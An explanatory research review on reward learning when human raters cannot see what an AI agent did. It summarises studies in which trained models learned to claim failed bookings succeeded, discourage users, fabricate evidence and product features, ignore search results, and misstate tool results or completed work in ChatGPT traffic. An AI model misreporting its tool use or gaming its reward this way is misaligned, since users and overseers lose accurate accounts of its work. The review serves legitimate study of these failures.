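In the NumPy example, a silent log can again mean either that the agent installed NumPy quietly or that it skipped it. This time the developer can work out the value of skipping from other logs. An agent that tries NumPy first and visibly fails scores 1 point less than one that does nothing. The developer can add that point back to the score of an agent that installs Python and then visibly fails at NumPy, which gives the value of installing Python and skipping NumPy.

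The remaining step is to divide the difference in scores by the rater's trust. A rater with a trust of 0.9 scores the silent log 4.5 points above Python alone, so the value of a quiet installation is 4.5 / 0.9 = 5, which is correct. The method fails only if the trust is exactly 0, because the score of a silent log then gives no information about the value of a quiet installation.

Such a subtraction is impossible for the two kinds of successful CUDA installation, because any log that one kind produces could also have come from the other.

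### Four simulated cases

Lang and colleagues tried the correction on both examples with the simulated rater from their earlier tests. They gave the algorithm the rater's exact beliefs and choice probabilities, set r = 1, and ran each example ten times. For each example, all ten runs ended with the same policy.

| Example | Chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF learns to | Belief-aware RLHF learns to | Best policy found? |
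|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% sure of a hidden failure | Discard errors | Discard errors | No |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% sure of a hidden failure | Attempt CUDA with normal logging | Stop after the driver | Yes |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% sure of a quiet installation | Skip NumPy | Install with default logging | Yes |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% sure of a quiet installation | Install with the verbose flag | Install with default logging | Yes |

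Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four cases, and belief-aware RLHF found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes, the second CUDA case, to luck, because the ambiguity was still present and the algorithm happened to settle on a harmless return function. The theory can explain the other two, both in the example without ambiguity.

They also construct a case in which some return functions that fit the ratings lead to policies even worse than the one that maximizes J_obs. They suggest looking for algorithms that favour safe return functions among those that fit, or that act cautiously when those functions disagree.

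The correction leaves the rater as poorly informed as before. In the second CUDA case, the rater still takes the silent log as a sign of a hidden failure, and so rates the better policy below the one that standard RLHF learns. A company using this method successfully could see its average ratings fall as its product improved, and would have to trust its model of the raters over the ratings.

### Getting the beliefs slightly wrong

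Nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly. Theorem 5.4 covers small mistakes about them, but only when no ambiguity remains. If the developer's version of B is off by a small amount ρ, the error in the inferred returns is at most the product of ρ, the size of the true returns, and a multiplier. The multiplier depends on B and grows as B comes closer to losing information. Lang and colleagues also bound how much worse the resulting policy can be.

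In the NumPy example, dividing by the wrong trust can lead training to the wrong policy. A rater with a trust of 0.1 scores the silent log half a point above Python alone. If the developer assumes a trust of 0.2, they value a quiet installation at 2.5 instead of 5. A visible installation with the verbose flag is worth 4, so training still selects the verbose flag. Any assumed trust above 0.125 leads to this mistake. If the rater's trust is 0.9, no assumed value leads to the wrong policy, because 4.5 divided by any probability is at least 4.5, which is more than 4.

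### Beliefs about features

A larger problem is that B has an entry for every possible history of a computer, and people don't hold beliefs of that kind. Leon Lang's later paper with Patrick Forré, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), instead describes raters as judging a few features, such as whether a program runs or has a security flaw. Each trajectory has a true strength for every feature, and the rater forms beliefs about those strengths from what they see. The rater's score is the sum of the believed strengths, each weighted by how much the rater likes or dislikes the feature. The earlier model, with its probabilities over whole trajectories, is a special case.

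The ambiguity then depends on which features raters believe they have seen. Theorem 2.11 in this paper shows that the ambiguity vanishes if the true features of every trajectory are a weighted sum of the feature lists that the rater believed in while rating. Applying the same weights to the ratings then gives the true return.

One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns programs with four features: vulnerability, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The rater sees four programs in full and notices no vulnerabilities, although one program has one. As a result, the ratings contain no information about how much the rater dislikes vulnerabilities, and a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the ratings perfectly. Adding a fifth program with a vulnerability that the rater does notice removes the ambiguity, even though the rater still misses the first one.

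Suppose a rater gives a program 3 points for being valid and −10 for having a vulnerability. Two valid programs each have a vulnerability, but the rater spots only one, so that program gets −7 and the other gets 3. A developer who knows that the rater missed the second flaw can subtract 3 from −7 and recover the true penalty of −10. A developer who assumes that the rater saw both flaws has two programs with identical features but ratings ten points apart, and an ordinary least-squares fit would give a penalty of −5, half the true one. But a developer usually can't know that the rater missed a flaw unless someone or something has found it.

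Knowledge about what people value can also make up for what the rater can't see. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a simplified version of the robot hand, in which a hand and a button occupy a two-by-two grid. The rater watches from below, so they can't tell which row the hand or the button is in. Some ambiguity remains if the algorithm allows different rewards for mirror-image positions, but it disappears if the algorithm assumes that only pressing the button can earn a reward and that mirror images are worth the same.

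### Showing the reward model only what the rater saw

Writing down a person's features and beliefs by hand is impractical, so Lang and Forré propose using the internal activations of a large language model. Their theory requires a belief model that is itself free of ambiguity and flexible enough to represent whatever returns and ratings the true one could produce, but it need not match the true one exactly. Other researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple directions in these activations, so there is some reason to hope that a capable model would meet these conditions.

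The simplest version applies when the rater's only limitation is missing information and the language model can't infer more from the rater's view than the rater can. It is ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model's input is only what the rater saw while it learns from the ratings, and the full trajectory when it later scores the policy's work.

This removes the misattribution that Lang and colleagues identified. In the CUDA example, a reward model that reads only the log learns to score a silent log at −2, which accurately predicts the rater's judgment. A standard reward model would learn a false score for hidden failures.

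Both halves of the procedure are necessary. If the reward model also receives only the log when it scores the policy, it gives every hidden failure −2 and training maximizes J_obs as before. The benefit therefore depends on the model generalizing from partial views to records that include events no rater was shown. It might learn from ratings of visible failures to score failures low, and might then recognize in the full record a failure whose error message the agent discarded.

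It would have more trouble learning r, the rater's extra dislike of concealment, because no log in the example shows an error being discarded. According to Lang and Forré, the general requirement is that raters at least sometimes believe each bad feature is present. A developer could meet this requirement by letting raters inspect the machine itself after some runs. Lang and colleagues mention related work by Mallen and Belrose on dividing a budget between expensive judgments from full views and cheap ones from partial views.

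The condition about inference is also hard to meet. A language model that reads a silent log may guess from a small detail that an installation failed. It would then attribute the rater's score to a failure the rater never suspected, which brings the misattribution back. For such cases, Lang and Forré suggest instructing the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model to read the rater's view. They acknowledge that a model may imitate a person in its answers without doing so in its internal activations. They describe the proposal as preliminary and leave testing it to future work.

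### Do people's beliefs change their ratings?

All of this assumes that people's ratings reflect their beliefs, and some direct evidence supports this. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied beliefs about how capable an agent is. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly should prefer the short road. If training on that preference produces a mediocre driver, the car may drive off the cliff.

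They therefore replace the returns in the choice formula with a measure of how good each action is if the agent continues as the rater imagines. They define the ideal belief as the one whose ratings produce the best policy that training can reach from a given set of comparisons. They also bound the loss when a rater's belief differs from this ideal. The ideal belief is often not that the agent will act optimally, and in their simulations, raters who assumed this often produced worse policies.

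In their human study, Dandekar and colleagues primed participants to hold different beliefs about the agent's capabilities, which produced a statistically significant change in their preferences. This supports the premise that beliefs affect ratings. But these beliefs concern what an agent can do, and Lang and colleagues' correction requires the probability that a person assigns to something an agent may have hidden. The result also suggests that such probabilities would be hard to measure, because if simple priming changes people's beliefs, a developer's instructions to annotators might change them too.

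### When the learner is missing information

In Lang and colleagues' model, the algorithm has the full record and the rater doesn't. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that has incomplete information. Its example is a chatbot that receives text and clicks but can't observe the user's goals, beliefs or mood. The learner has to estimate these with a model it learned from data, so its mistakes can accumulate over a conversation.

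The analysis divides the error in the learned reward into three parts. The first comes from having a limited number of comparisons and shrinks as people supply more. The second comes from the learner's inaccurate model of the hidden situation, and more comparisons alone don't remove it. The third comes from a mathematical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable when there is little data.

Errors in estimating the hidden situation stay bounded if the effect of past situations fades quickly enough. Zolnouri and Cayci express this condition as (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1. Here κ_P measures how much the possible next situations overlap across different current situations, and κ_Φ measures the same overlap for what the learner observes. Both are at most 1. If κ_Φ is one half, κ_P has to exceed 0.6. That is demanding for an agent that edits files, since a deleted file tends to stay deleted, which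 limits the overlap between what can follow if the file was deleted and what can follow if it wasn't.

A chatbot can have both problems. The user doesn't see what its tools returned, and the reward model has no access to what the user wanted. Better inference about the user would address only the second problem.

### Asking the model what happened

The rater could also ask the model what happened. The model received the tool results, so it may have information about whether CUDA was installed even when the log doesn't show it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, sets out the problem of reliably extracting such information from a model. According to Lang and colleagues, people who see only part of a situation need to be able to query the AI system's knowledge of the rest to give accurate feedback. A developer who could do this reliably might not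 need to model the rater's beliefs.

The answers are hard to train. Suppose a developer asks "Did the installation fail?" after every run, and a rater marks the replies. When the log shows an error or a success, the rater can check the reply. On those runs, a model that reports what happened and a model that reports what a reader of the log would conclude give the same replies and earn the same marks. They differ when the log shows neither, but then the rater can't tell which reply is right. The ambiguity in the returns therefore also arises in the answers. A confident but mistaken rater makes the problem worse by giving the truthful reply the lower mark.

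Having someone inspect the machine after some of the silent runs would distinguish between the two models on runs of that kind. It wouldn't help with questions that nobody can check, which are the ones where people would most want the model's knowledge. Lang and colleagues add that the model may represent the situation in concepts that don't match the rater's, so finding the relevant knowledge wouldn't immediately produce an answer a person can use.

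In 2024 they called the problem unsolved, citing Christiano and Xu's 2022 summary of the results of a prize for solving it. Researchers have since tried reading a model's activations directly instead of asking it questions. Lang and Forré cite several studies in which a simple linear test on the activations could sometimes predict whether a statement was true, even when the model's output was false. They also note that other researchers interpret these findings differently. A test that detected what people generally believe, rather than what is true, would do equally well on any statement that people judge correctly.

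## Training experiments with raters who could not check the work

The theory describes what an ideal learner would learn from unlimited ratings. Several teams have also trained real language models, mostly small ones, on ratings that did not depend on what the model had done, and measured what the models learned.

A clean test of whether blind spots cause misreporting would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, using raters from the same pool who see the whole trajectory for one copy and only part of it for the other. If only the copy rated on partial trajectories learned to misreport, the restricted view would be the cause. Most of the published experiments instead compare a model with itself before training. This comparison can show that training changed the model, but not why the raters went wrong. An action may have been hidden, the raters may have lacked the time or skill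 to check it, or its consequences may not have arrived yet.

### Failed bookings that users never see

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to the flight request in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to help users book tickets. In these scenarios the booking tool returns an error, but the user sees only the assistant's messages and rates it on those. A second copy of the same model, rather than real people, wrote the users' replies and gave their ratings, in two-turn conversations that began from 12,800 different situations.

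Williams and colleagues trained the model in rounds with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which uses separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of paired comparisons. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users and was then trained on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to stop mentioning it. Sometimes it told the user that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes it asked for more details as though it had never called the tool. It also learned to cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Only the claim of success is a false statement about the tool call, so the question about the weather would pass a check that compared each sentence with the log.

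This fits the rough extension of the CUDA example above, in which a rater who reads only the agent's message rewards false claims even at low levels of trust. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden tool call, because the simulated users couldn't see the error and also disliked hearing about it. Williams and colleagues report no run in their main experiments in which the users see the failed call. Such a run would probably remove the incentive to lie, since the user would know at once. It might well leave the incentive to talk the user out of the trip, because an honest report of failure would still earn a low rating. Since the tool failed, the booking task also doesn't test whether a model would skip work it could have done.

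Williams and colleagues also tried a second rater, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that vetoed harmful conversations before they entered the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from learning to claim false successes, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the researchers consider harder to detect. Mixing in standard safety data did little to prevent harmful behaviour across their tasks, even at up to 75% of the training data.

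A hidden tool call affects all users alike, but a model can also exploit weaknesses that only some users have. In a separate task, simulated users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as drug use, and some of them gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit. When only 2% of users rated replies this way, the model learned to recognize them from background information in the prompt and encouraged their habits, while behaving properly with everyone else. A model trained on real users might similarly learn which of them never open the activity record, though nobody has shown this. Larger models are not obviously safer, since the harmful behaviours also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, up to the version with 27 billion parameters.

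### Evaluators with three minutes

In the best-known study with human evaluators, the evaluators were short of time, although nothing was hidden from them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used a reading task and a programming task. In the reading task, a model based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team hired 35 experienced readers through the freelance site Upwork as evaluators. They could see the passage on screen and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a version of Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs. The evaluators were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests.

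For each task, the evaluators judged the model's output on 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced it. The reading model went through RLHF twice, with a different reward model each time.

| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of answers to such questions | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
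| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column is the false positive rate, which Wen and colleagues computed only on questions that both versions got wrong. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than chance.

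The evaluators spent at least as much time checking the output after RLHF as before. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). But the output had changed. On the reading task, the model tended to invent evidence both before and after RLHF. The earlier evidence was sometimes nonsensical, while evaluators found the later evidence more convincing, and in one case it included made-up statistics. The later programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied more on tests than on reading the code. One wrong program from the later model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The earlier model's program for the same problem was also wrong but passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, and its clear layout made the mistake easy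 to find.

In the reading task, the problem was probably a lack of time rather than skill, because the correct answers come from small groups of people who read without a time limit. The cause is less clear in the programming task. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the dataset has an average of 34, and thinking of an input that breaks a program takes skill as well as time. Wen and colleagues varied neither the time limit nor the evaluators' ability, so their data can't show whether time or skill was the problem.

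These evaluators also did not train the model, so the three minutes they had helps explain why they were fooled, but not why the model became better at fooling people. The first reward model for the reading task imitated people who had worked without a time limit in an earlier study. The second learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask questions and compare two chatbots' answers. The programming reward was a script that passed any program that succeeded on the two simplest tests in the dataset. Wen and colleagues designed it to resemble the checks that people made in the pilot.

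The graders used in training therefore also lacked some information. The script had only the results of two tests. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues list the first reward model's inputs as the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, but not the passage. If the list is complete, that reward model could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. The same list gives the policy only the question and the options, which would also explain why both versions made up evidence.

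As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for correct answers, or for programs that passed all the tests, and had people judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the harm, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The control is not quite a test of honesty, though, because this model's explanations on the reading task were unconvincing, so evaluators often chose "not sure", which counted as disapproval. It also changes the reward rather than showing the same rater more of the same work.

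The paper appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They attribute a significant portion of the findings largely to these bugs. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. Carroll also co-led the booking experiment, and the three state explicitly that they are not questioning the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

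A failed rerun of one experiment weakens the paper's central claim that misleading behaviour emerges from a standard RLHF setup without anyone arranging for it, though it doesn't refute the other experiments. The human judgments still show that evaluators accepted more wrong outputs from these particular models. If bugs made the rewards easy to exploit, the control with the correct reward would look much the same, so it can't be used to rebut the criticism. The 24-point rise in false positives on the reading task is therefore poor evidence about what happens in ordinary training.

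### Rating before and after the purchase

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the model, the task and the rater the same and varied what the rater knew. They trained chatbots to advise customers, using either immediate or hindsight feedback. With immediate feedback, the rater judges the conversation as soon as it ends and the customer has decided what to buy. With hindsight feedback, the rater first learns how the decision turned out.

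In the main task, a customer chooses among three products, such as televisions, or buys nothing. The customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but has to ask the chatbot about the products' features because only the chatbot can read the table that lists them. The true utility of the conversation is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the customer buys a product that fails the requirement. If the product is suitable, the true utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when another suitable television cost $800 scores 0.8.

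Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers and raters in training and generated the outcomes. The chatbots were two smaller Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and each task had 10,000 training comparisons. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero, so the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility rose together. When trained on hindsight ratings, the same chatbot told the customer that no television met the requirement.

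Liang and colleagues also varied how much hindsight the raters got. Partial hindsight, which gave raters limited information about the outcome, as a real buyer might have, was enough to make utility positive. Full information brought satisfaction and utility still closer together. Restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses produced the same contrast between immediate and hindsight ratings.

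The theory's lemma about two policies covers the case where utility falls while satisfaction rises. As the theory predicted, direct preference optimization did not avoid this problem. Hindsight greatly improved the results with or without a reward model.

They then tested two of these chatbots, both trained by direct preference optimization, with 200 people in an online study of ten shopping scenarios. The participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep the product.

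| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collects a rating at the end of each chat would see only the first row, which slightly favours the worse chatbot. That chatbot's average later fell from 3.74 to 2.65, a fairly direct measure of how much people overestimated the service when they first rated it. The other chatbot's average hardly changed. The setting was artificial, since participants picked from a few fixed questions and received prepared answers, but the participants were real people and the differences are large.

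In the shop experiment, the raters mostly lacked facts that were already available when they gave their ratings. Whether a television has 8K resolution is settled before the customer rates the chat, and the chatbot has the answer in its product table. A rater with access to that table could have caught the false claim immediately. Raters would lack knowledge of the future if they were judging a chatbot's claims about a restaurant that nobody had visited yet. The experiment is therefore more relevant to hidden tool results than the word "hindsight" in its title suggests, because the model reads the product table as it would a page of search results, and the rater depends on what the model reports.

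Hindsight works because Liang and colleagues draw the outcome from a separate simulation that does not depend on the chatbot's text. The simulation may be wrong about televisions, but the chatbot can't improve its score by describing them more attractively. It can still influence whether the customer buys at all. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. An assistant that talks users out of a booking, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, would leave such raters with little new information for their second rating.

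Raters also need to see the outcomes that matter. In another task from Williams and colleagues, simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, then acted on the advice and continued the conversation. The simulation gave users who chose the harmful action a good experience at first, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the negative consequences. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, but it shows what can happen when raters see an early pleasant consequence and not the later damage.

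*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later paper, compares a model before and after RLHF and also reports that satisfaction and misleading language rose together. More than 80% of the trained model's responses earned the top rating, an increase of 48% over the baseline. On a shopping benchmark called Marketplace, all four kinds of misleading language measured became more frequent. On questions about politics, vague "weasel words" increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with selected true statements, rose by about 4% each. These results extend the pattern to another subject but are weaker evidence of its cause than Liang and colleagues' comparison, because what the evaluator can see doesn't change.

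### Searches that make no difference to the answer

A model can also make a tool call that everyone can see and then ignore the result. This concerns research agents, which answer questions by running a series of searches, reading what comes back and deciding what to look up next. Developers often train them with a reward of this form:

R = λ × R_format + (1 − λ) × R_answer

R_format measures whether the tool calls and other parts of the output have the right structure, R_answer measures whether the final answer is correct, and λ sets the balance between them. The formula does not use the text that the search returned. A model that remembers or guesses the answer therefore receives the same reward whether it uses the results of a well-formed search or ignores them.

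*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines tool-call hacking as an agent scoring well on format and correctness while its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what its tools return. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, traces such failures to rewards that check final answers and ignore the steps.

This rater's limitation differs from that of the users with the failed booking. The training program had every search result but didn't use them for scoring. Reading them would have helped only partly, because no log records whether a sentence in the answer came from a web page or from the model's memory. To find that out, someone has to change the page and check whether the answer changes too.

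Ma and colleagues looked for the problem in two ways, first by counting tool calls. They retrained an existing research agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools, and 94.6% of its calls then went to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that opens pages. Its calls had concentrated on fewer and fewer tools during training. An LLM grader also scored the retrained agent lower than the original on five of seven sets of questions. These results show that the agent used its tools poorly, but not that it ignored what they returned, since an agent that relied on the short extracts in search results could produce the same numbers.

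In their other test, which is closer to the definition of tool-call hacking, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content" and left its structure intact. DeepResearcher then wrote that it had found the information it wanted. They print one such case and describe the behaviour as consistent across queries, but they give no rate. The experiment therefore shows that tool-call hacking can happen, but not how common it was.

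They then changed the reward. Every search result receives an identification number. After each search, the agent has to declare whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the numbers of the ones it will use. The new reward has three parts, with equal weight:

- A citation score gives +1 for each step in which the declaration has the right form, agrees with the citations and refers to results that exist, and −1 otherwise. It doesn't check whether a cited result supports anything.
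- A sensitivity score tests one step by altering the evidence. If the agent called the results helpful, the program swaps the cited text for something irrelevant and measures how far the agent's probability of saying "yes" falls. A fall from 90% to 30% earns 0.6 points, and no change earns nothing. If the agent called the results unhelpful, the program inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards a rise.
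- An answer score starts mainly as a measure of how well the cited results support the answer, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. As the agent's accuracy improves, the weight shifts to whether the answer is correct.

The sensitivity score comes close to testing whether the agent uses the text, but it tests the agent's declaration, not its final answer. An agent could learn to say "no" to irrelevant text and still answer from memory. The inserted passage also need not be true, so the score rewards the agent for noticing relevance rather than accuracy. The check on whether evidence supports the answer partly covers this gap, but its weight falls as training goes on.

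An agent trained this way from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct scored 4 to 11 percentage points higher than the retrained DeepResearcher on all seven question sets, as measured by the LLM grader. It also spread its tool calls more evenly. When it received the word "content" instead of a search result, it wrote that the search was unhelpful and that it would try another tool. On a set of biomedical questions, adding a useless tool cut the original DeepResearcher's score from 38.9 to 31.8, while the new agent's score fell only from 45.6 to 43.9.

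Widening what the reward takes into account is a plausible reason for the improvement, but not the only one. The new agent also used a different reasoning format and first learned to imitate worked examples written by GPT-5. Imitation alone can't explain the gain, since an agent trained only this way did much worse than the retrained DeepResearcher, but it could have given reinforcement learning a better starting point. Accuracy also doesn't measure tool-call hacking. A direct comparison would use the share of each agent's answers that stay the same after someone corrupts the evidence, which Ma and colleagues don't report.

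### No direct comparison with human raters

No published experiment appears to have used human raters to train the same tool-using model under two conditions, one where raters saw everything the model did and one where they saw only part of it. The shopping study has the closest design because it changes only what the rater knows, but its chatbots read a table rather than take actions, and a language model supplied the ratings used in training. The booking study has a real hidden tool call but no condition in which users can see it.

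Simulated raters are a reasonable way to study how a given set of ratings affects the trained model, but they are weaker evidence of which ratings people would give. In a simulation, the rater's trust in the agent's claims depends on a language model and its instructions. A real user whose agent once reported a booking it never made might be much harder to satisfy the next time.

Williams and colleagues say they did not use real people because of cost and ethics, since they would have had to deploy a misbehaving model repeatedly and collect new ratings each time. Training on a fixed set of comparisons avoids the repeated deployment. Raters could judge the same pairs of trajectories, with only half the raters seeing the tool results, and a developer could train one copy of the model on each group's choices. If each copy needed 10,000 comparisons, as in the shopping study, and each comparison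 took three minutes, the rating would take about 1,000 hours. Wen and colleagues used 150 hours for their whole human study. The raters who see the tool results would probably need more than three minutes per comparison.

The simulated version would cost far less. Someone could rerun the booking task with the error message visible to the users.

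## Production traffic: how often chatbots misstate their tool use

OpenAI has published figures on how often its own chatbots misreport their work in everyday use, which the experiments with the booking assistant and the shopping chatbots can't show. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reported rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who had earlier run the booking experiment, worked on this study at OpenAI.

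### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers often test a new model on prompts they wrote themselves or picked because an earlier model handled them badly. Such prompts can show what might go wrong, but not how often it will happen in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues wanted to forecast that frequency before release.

The researchers took real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. For example, if someone had asked GPT-5.2 for the cheapest flight to Oslo, the simulation would delete GPT-5.2's answer and everything after it, and GPT-5.4 would answer instead. LLM graders checked the new replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share flagged as their forecast of how often it would occur after release. Once the new model was released, the same graders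 used the same instructions to check a sample of its production traffic, meaning its real conversations with users.

The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, and it judged only the last reply in each conversation. For categories that involve misleading the user, it also read the model's chain of thought, which OpenAI doesn't make public. It could therefore catch a reply that contradicted the model's own reasoning, even if the reply looked fine to the user. (Forecasts from public conversations became only somewhat less accurate when graders went without the chain of thought.)

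For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The researchers therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the results, but they made some of them after the release.

### The rates

Four of the 20 categories concern false claims about tools or work. The table gives the number of flagged replies per 100,000 assistant replies, with or without tool use.

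| Category | What the model does | GPT-5.2, real traffic | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | Misstates what a tool returned, or invents results that supposedly came from a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | Claims to have completed the task or answered the question without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Calculator hacking | Uses the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
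| Claims background work | Tells the user that it is working in the background when it isn't | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

In the flight example, quoting €139 when the airline's page showed €159 would be lying about tools. Saying the fare is in the spreadsheet when the row is empty would be misrepresenting completion, and promising to keep watching the price when no process is running would be claiming background work. The claim to have compared "the available airlines" after two sites failed to load is harder to classify, but it may belong in a fifth category, concealing uncertainty, which covers presenting incomplete information as complete. The rate for that category rose only slightly, from 244.0 to 246.8.

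For GPT-5.4, the graders flagged about one reply in 480 for lying about tools and one in 390 for misrepresenting completion. If their use is typical and the labels are right, someone who gets 20 replies a day would see a false claim about a tool roughly every 24 days. Because one reply can fall into several categories, the share of replies with at least one of the four problems is between about one in 390, if every flagged reply also misrepresented completion, and one in 200, if no reply had more than one problem.

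These rates understate how often a model misreports when it uses a tool, because many replies involve no tool. Williams and colleagues don't report how many do. If one reply in five used a tool and all the false claims came from those replies, the rate among them would be about 1%. The missing figure also makes models harder to compare. A model that searches more often has more chances to misstate a result, so its rate per reply could be higher even if it is just as honest about each search.

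Chance can't account for the tripling in lying about tools. The samples contained roughly 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4, so the two rates correspond to about 130 and 1,450 flagged replies. Changes over time are a more serious complication. The GPT-5.2 sample covers seven weeks and the GPT-5.4 sample two. Williams and colleagues found that rates for a single model often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI kept updating the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. However, the largest changes between models were bigger than the largest changes within a single model. The difference between 256.0 and 259.1 is therefore negligible, while the change from 65.0 to 206.8 probably reflects a real difference between the two deployments.

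### What the forecasts add

The forecast rate of lying about tools, 198.2, was only 4% below the rate in real traffic. GPT-5.4 produced that forecast rate while replying to users in older conversations with GPT-5.2, so the increase seems to have come from the new model and its software. If it had come from users asking different things in March, replaying those conversations should have given a rate closer to 65.

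The simulation was sometimes badly wrong, though, and the worst case also involved a tool. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. In the flight example, the chatbot would type the conversion from kroner to euros into the browser tool and present this as a search. The result might well be correct, but the user would think that a web page supported it. This differs from the tool-call hacking that Ma and colleagues described, where an agent runs a real search and ignores the results.

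OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, classifies calculator hacking as reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in training in a way the developers didn't intend. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers found in these releases. They calculate that an automated search through simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have revealed it before the model's release.

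GPT-5.1's habit of using search as a calculator seems to come from the model rather than from the conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1 used search as a calculator about as often in these conversations as with its own users.

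For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but it rose to 35.2, 21 times the forecast. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again inside the simulation. The model and the messages now matched real traffic, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors remained, including this one. The researchers estimate that their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 if the simulated environment had matched the real one.

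They suspect the main fault was generating replies with software that differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since corrected this. Tools cause further difficulties. A web search in April doesn't return what it returned in January, and they can't safely let a candidate model edit a user's real files just to see what it would do.

The failed forecast weakens the inference about lying about tools, because the same flawed simulation produced the forecast for that category, and errors from different sources can cancel out. It doesn't affect the 35.2, which comes from real conversations. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, although it was closer for 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least half.

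### How far to trust the labels

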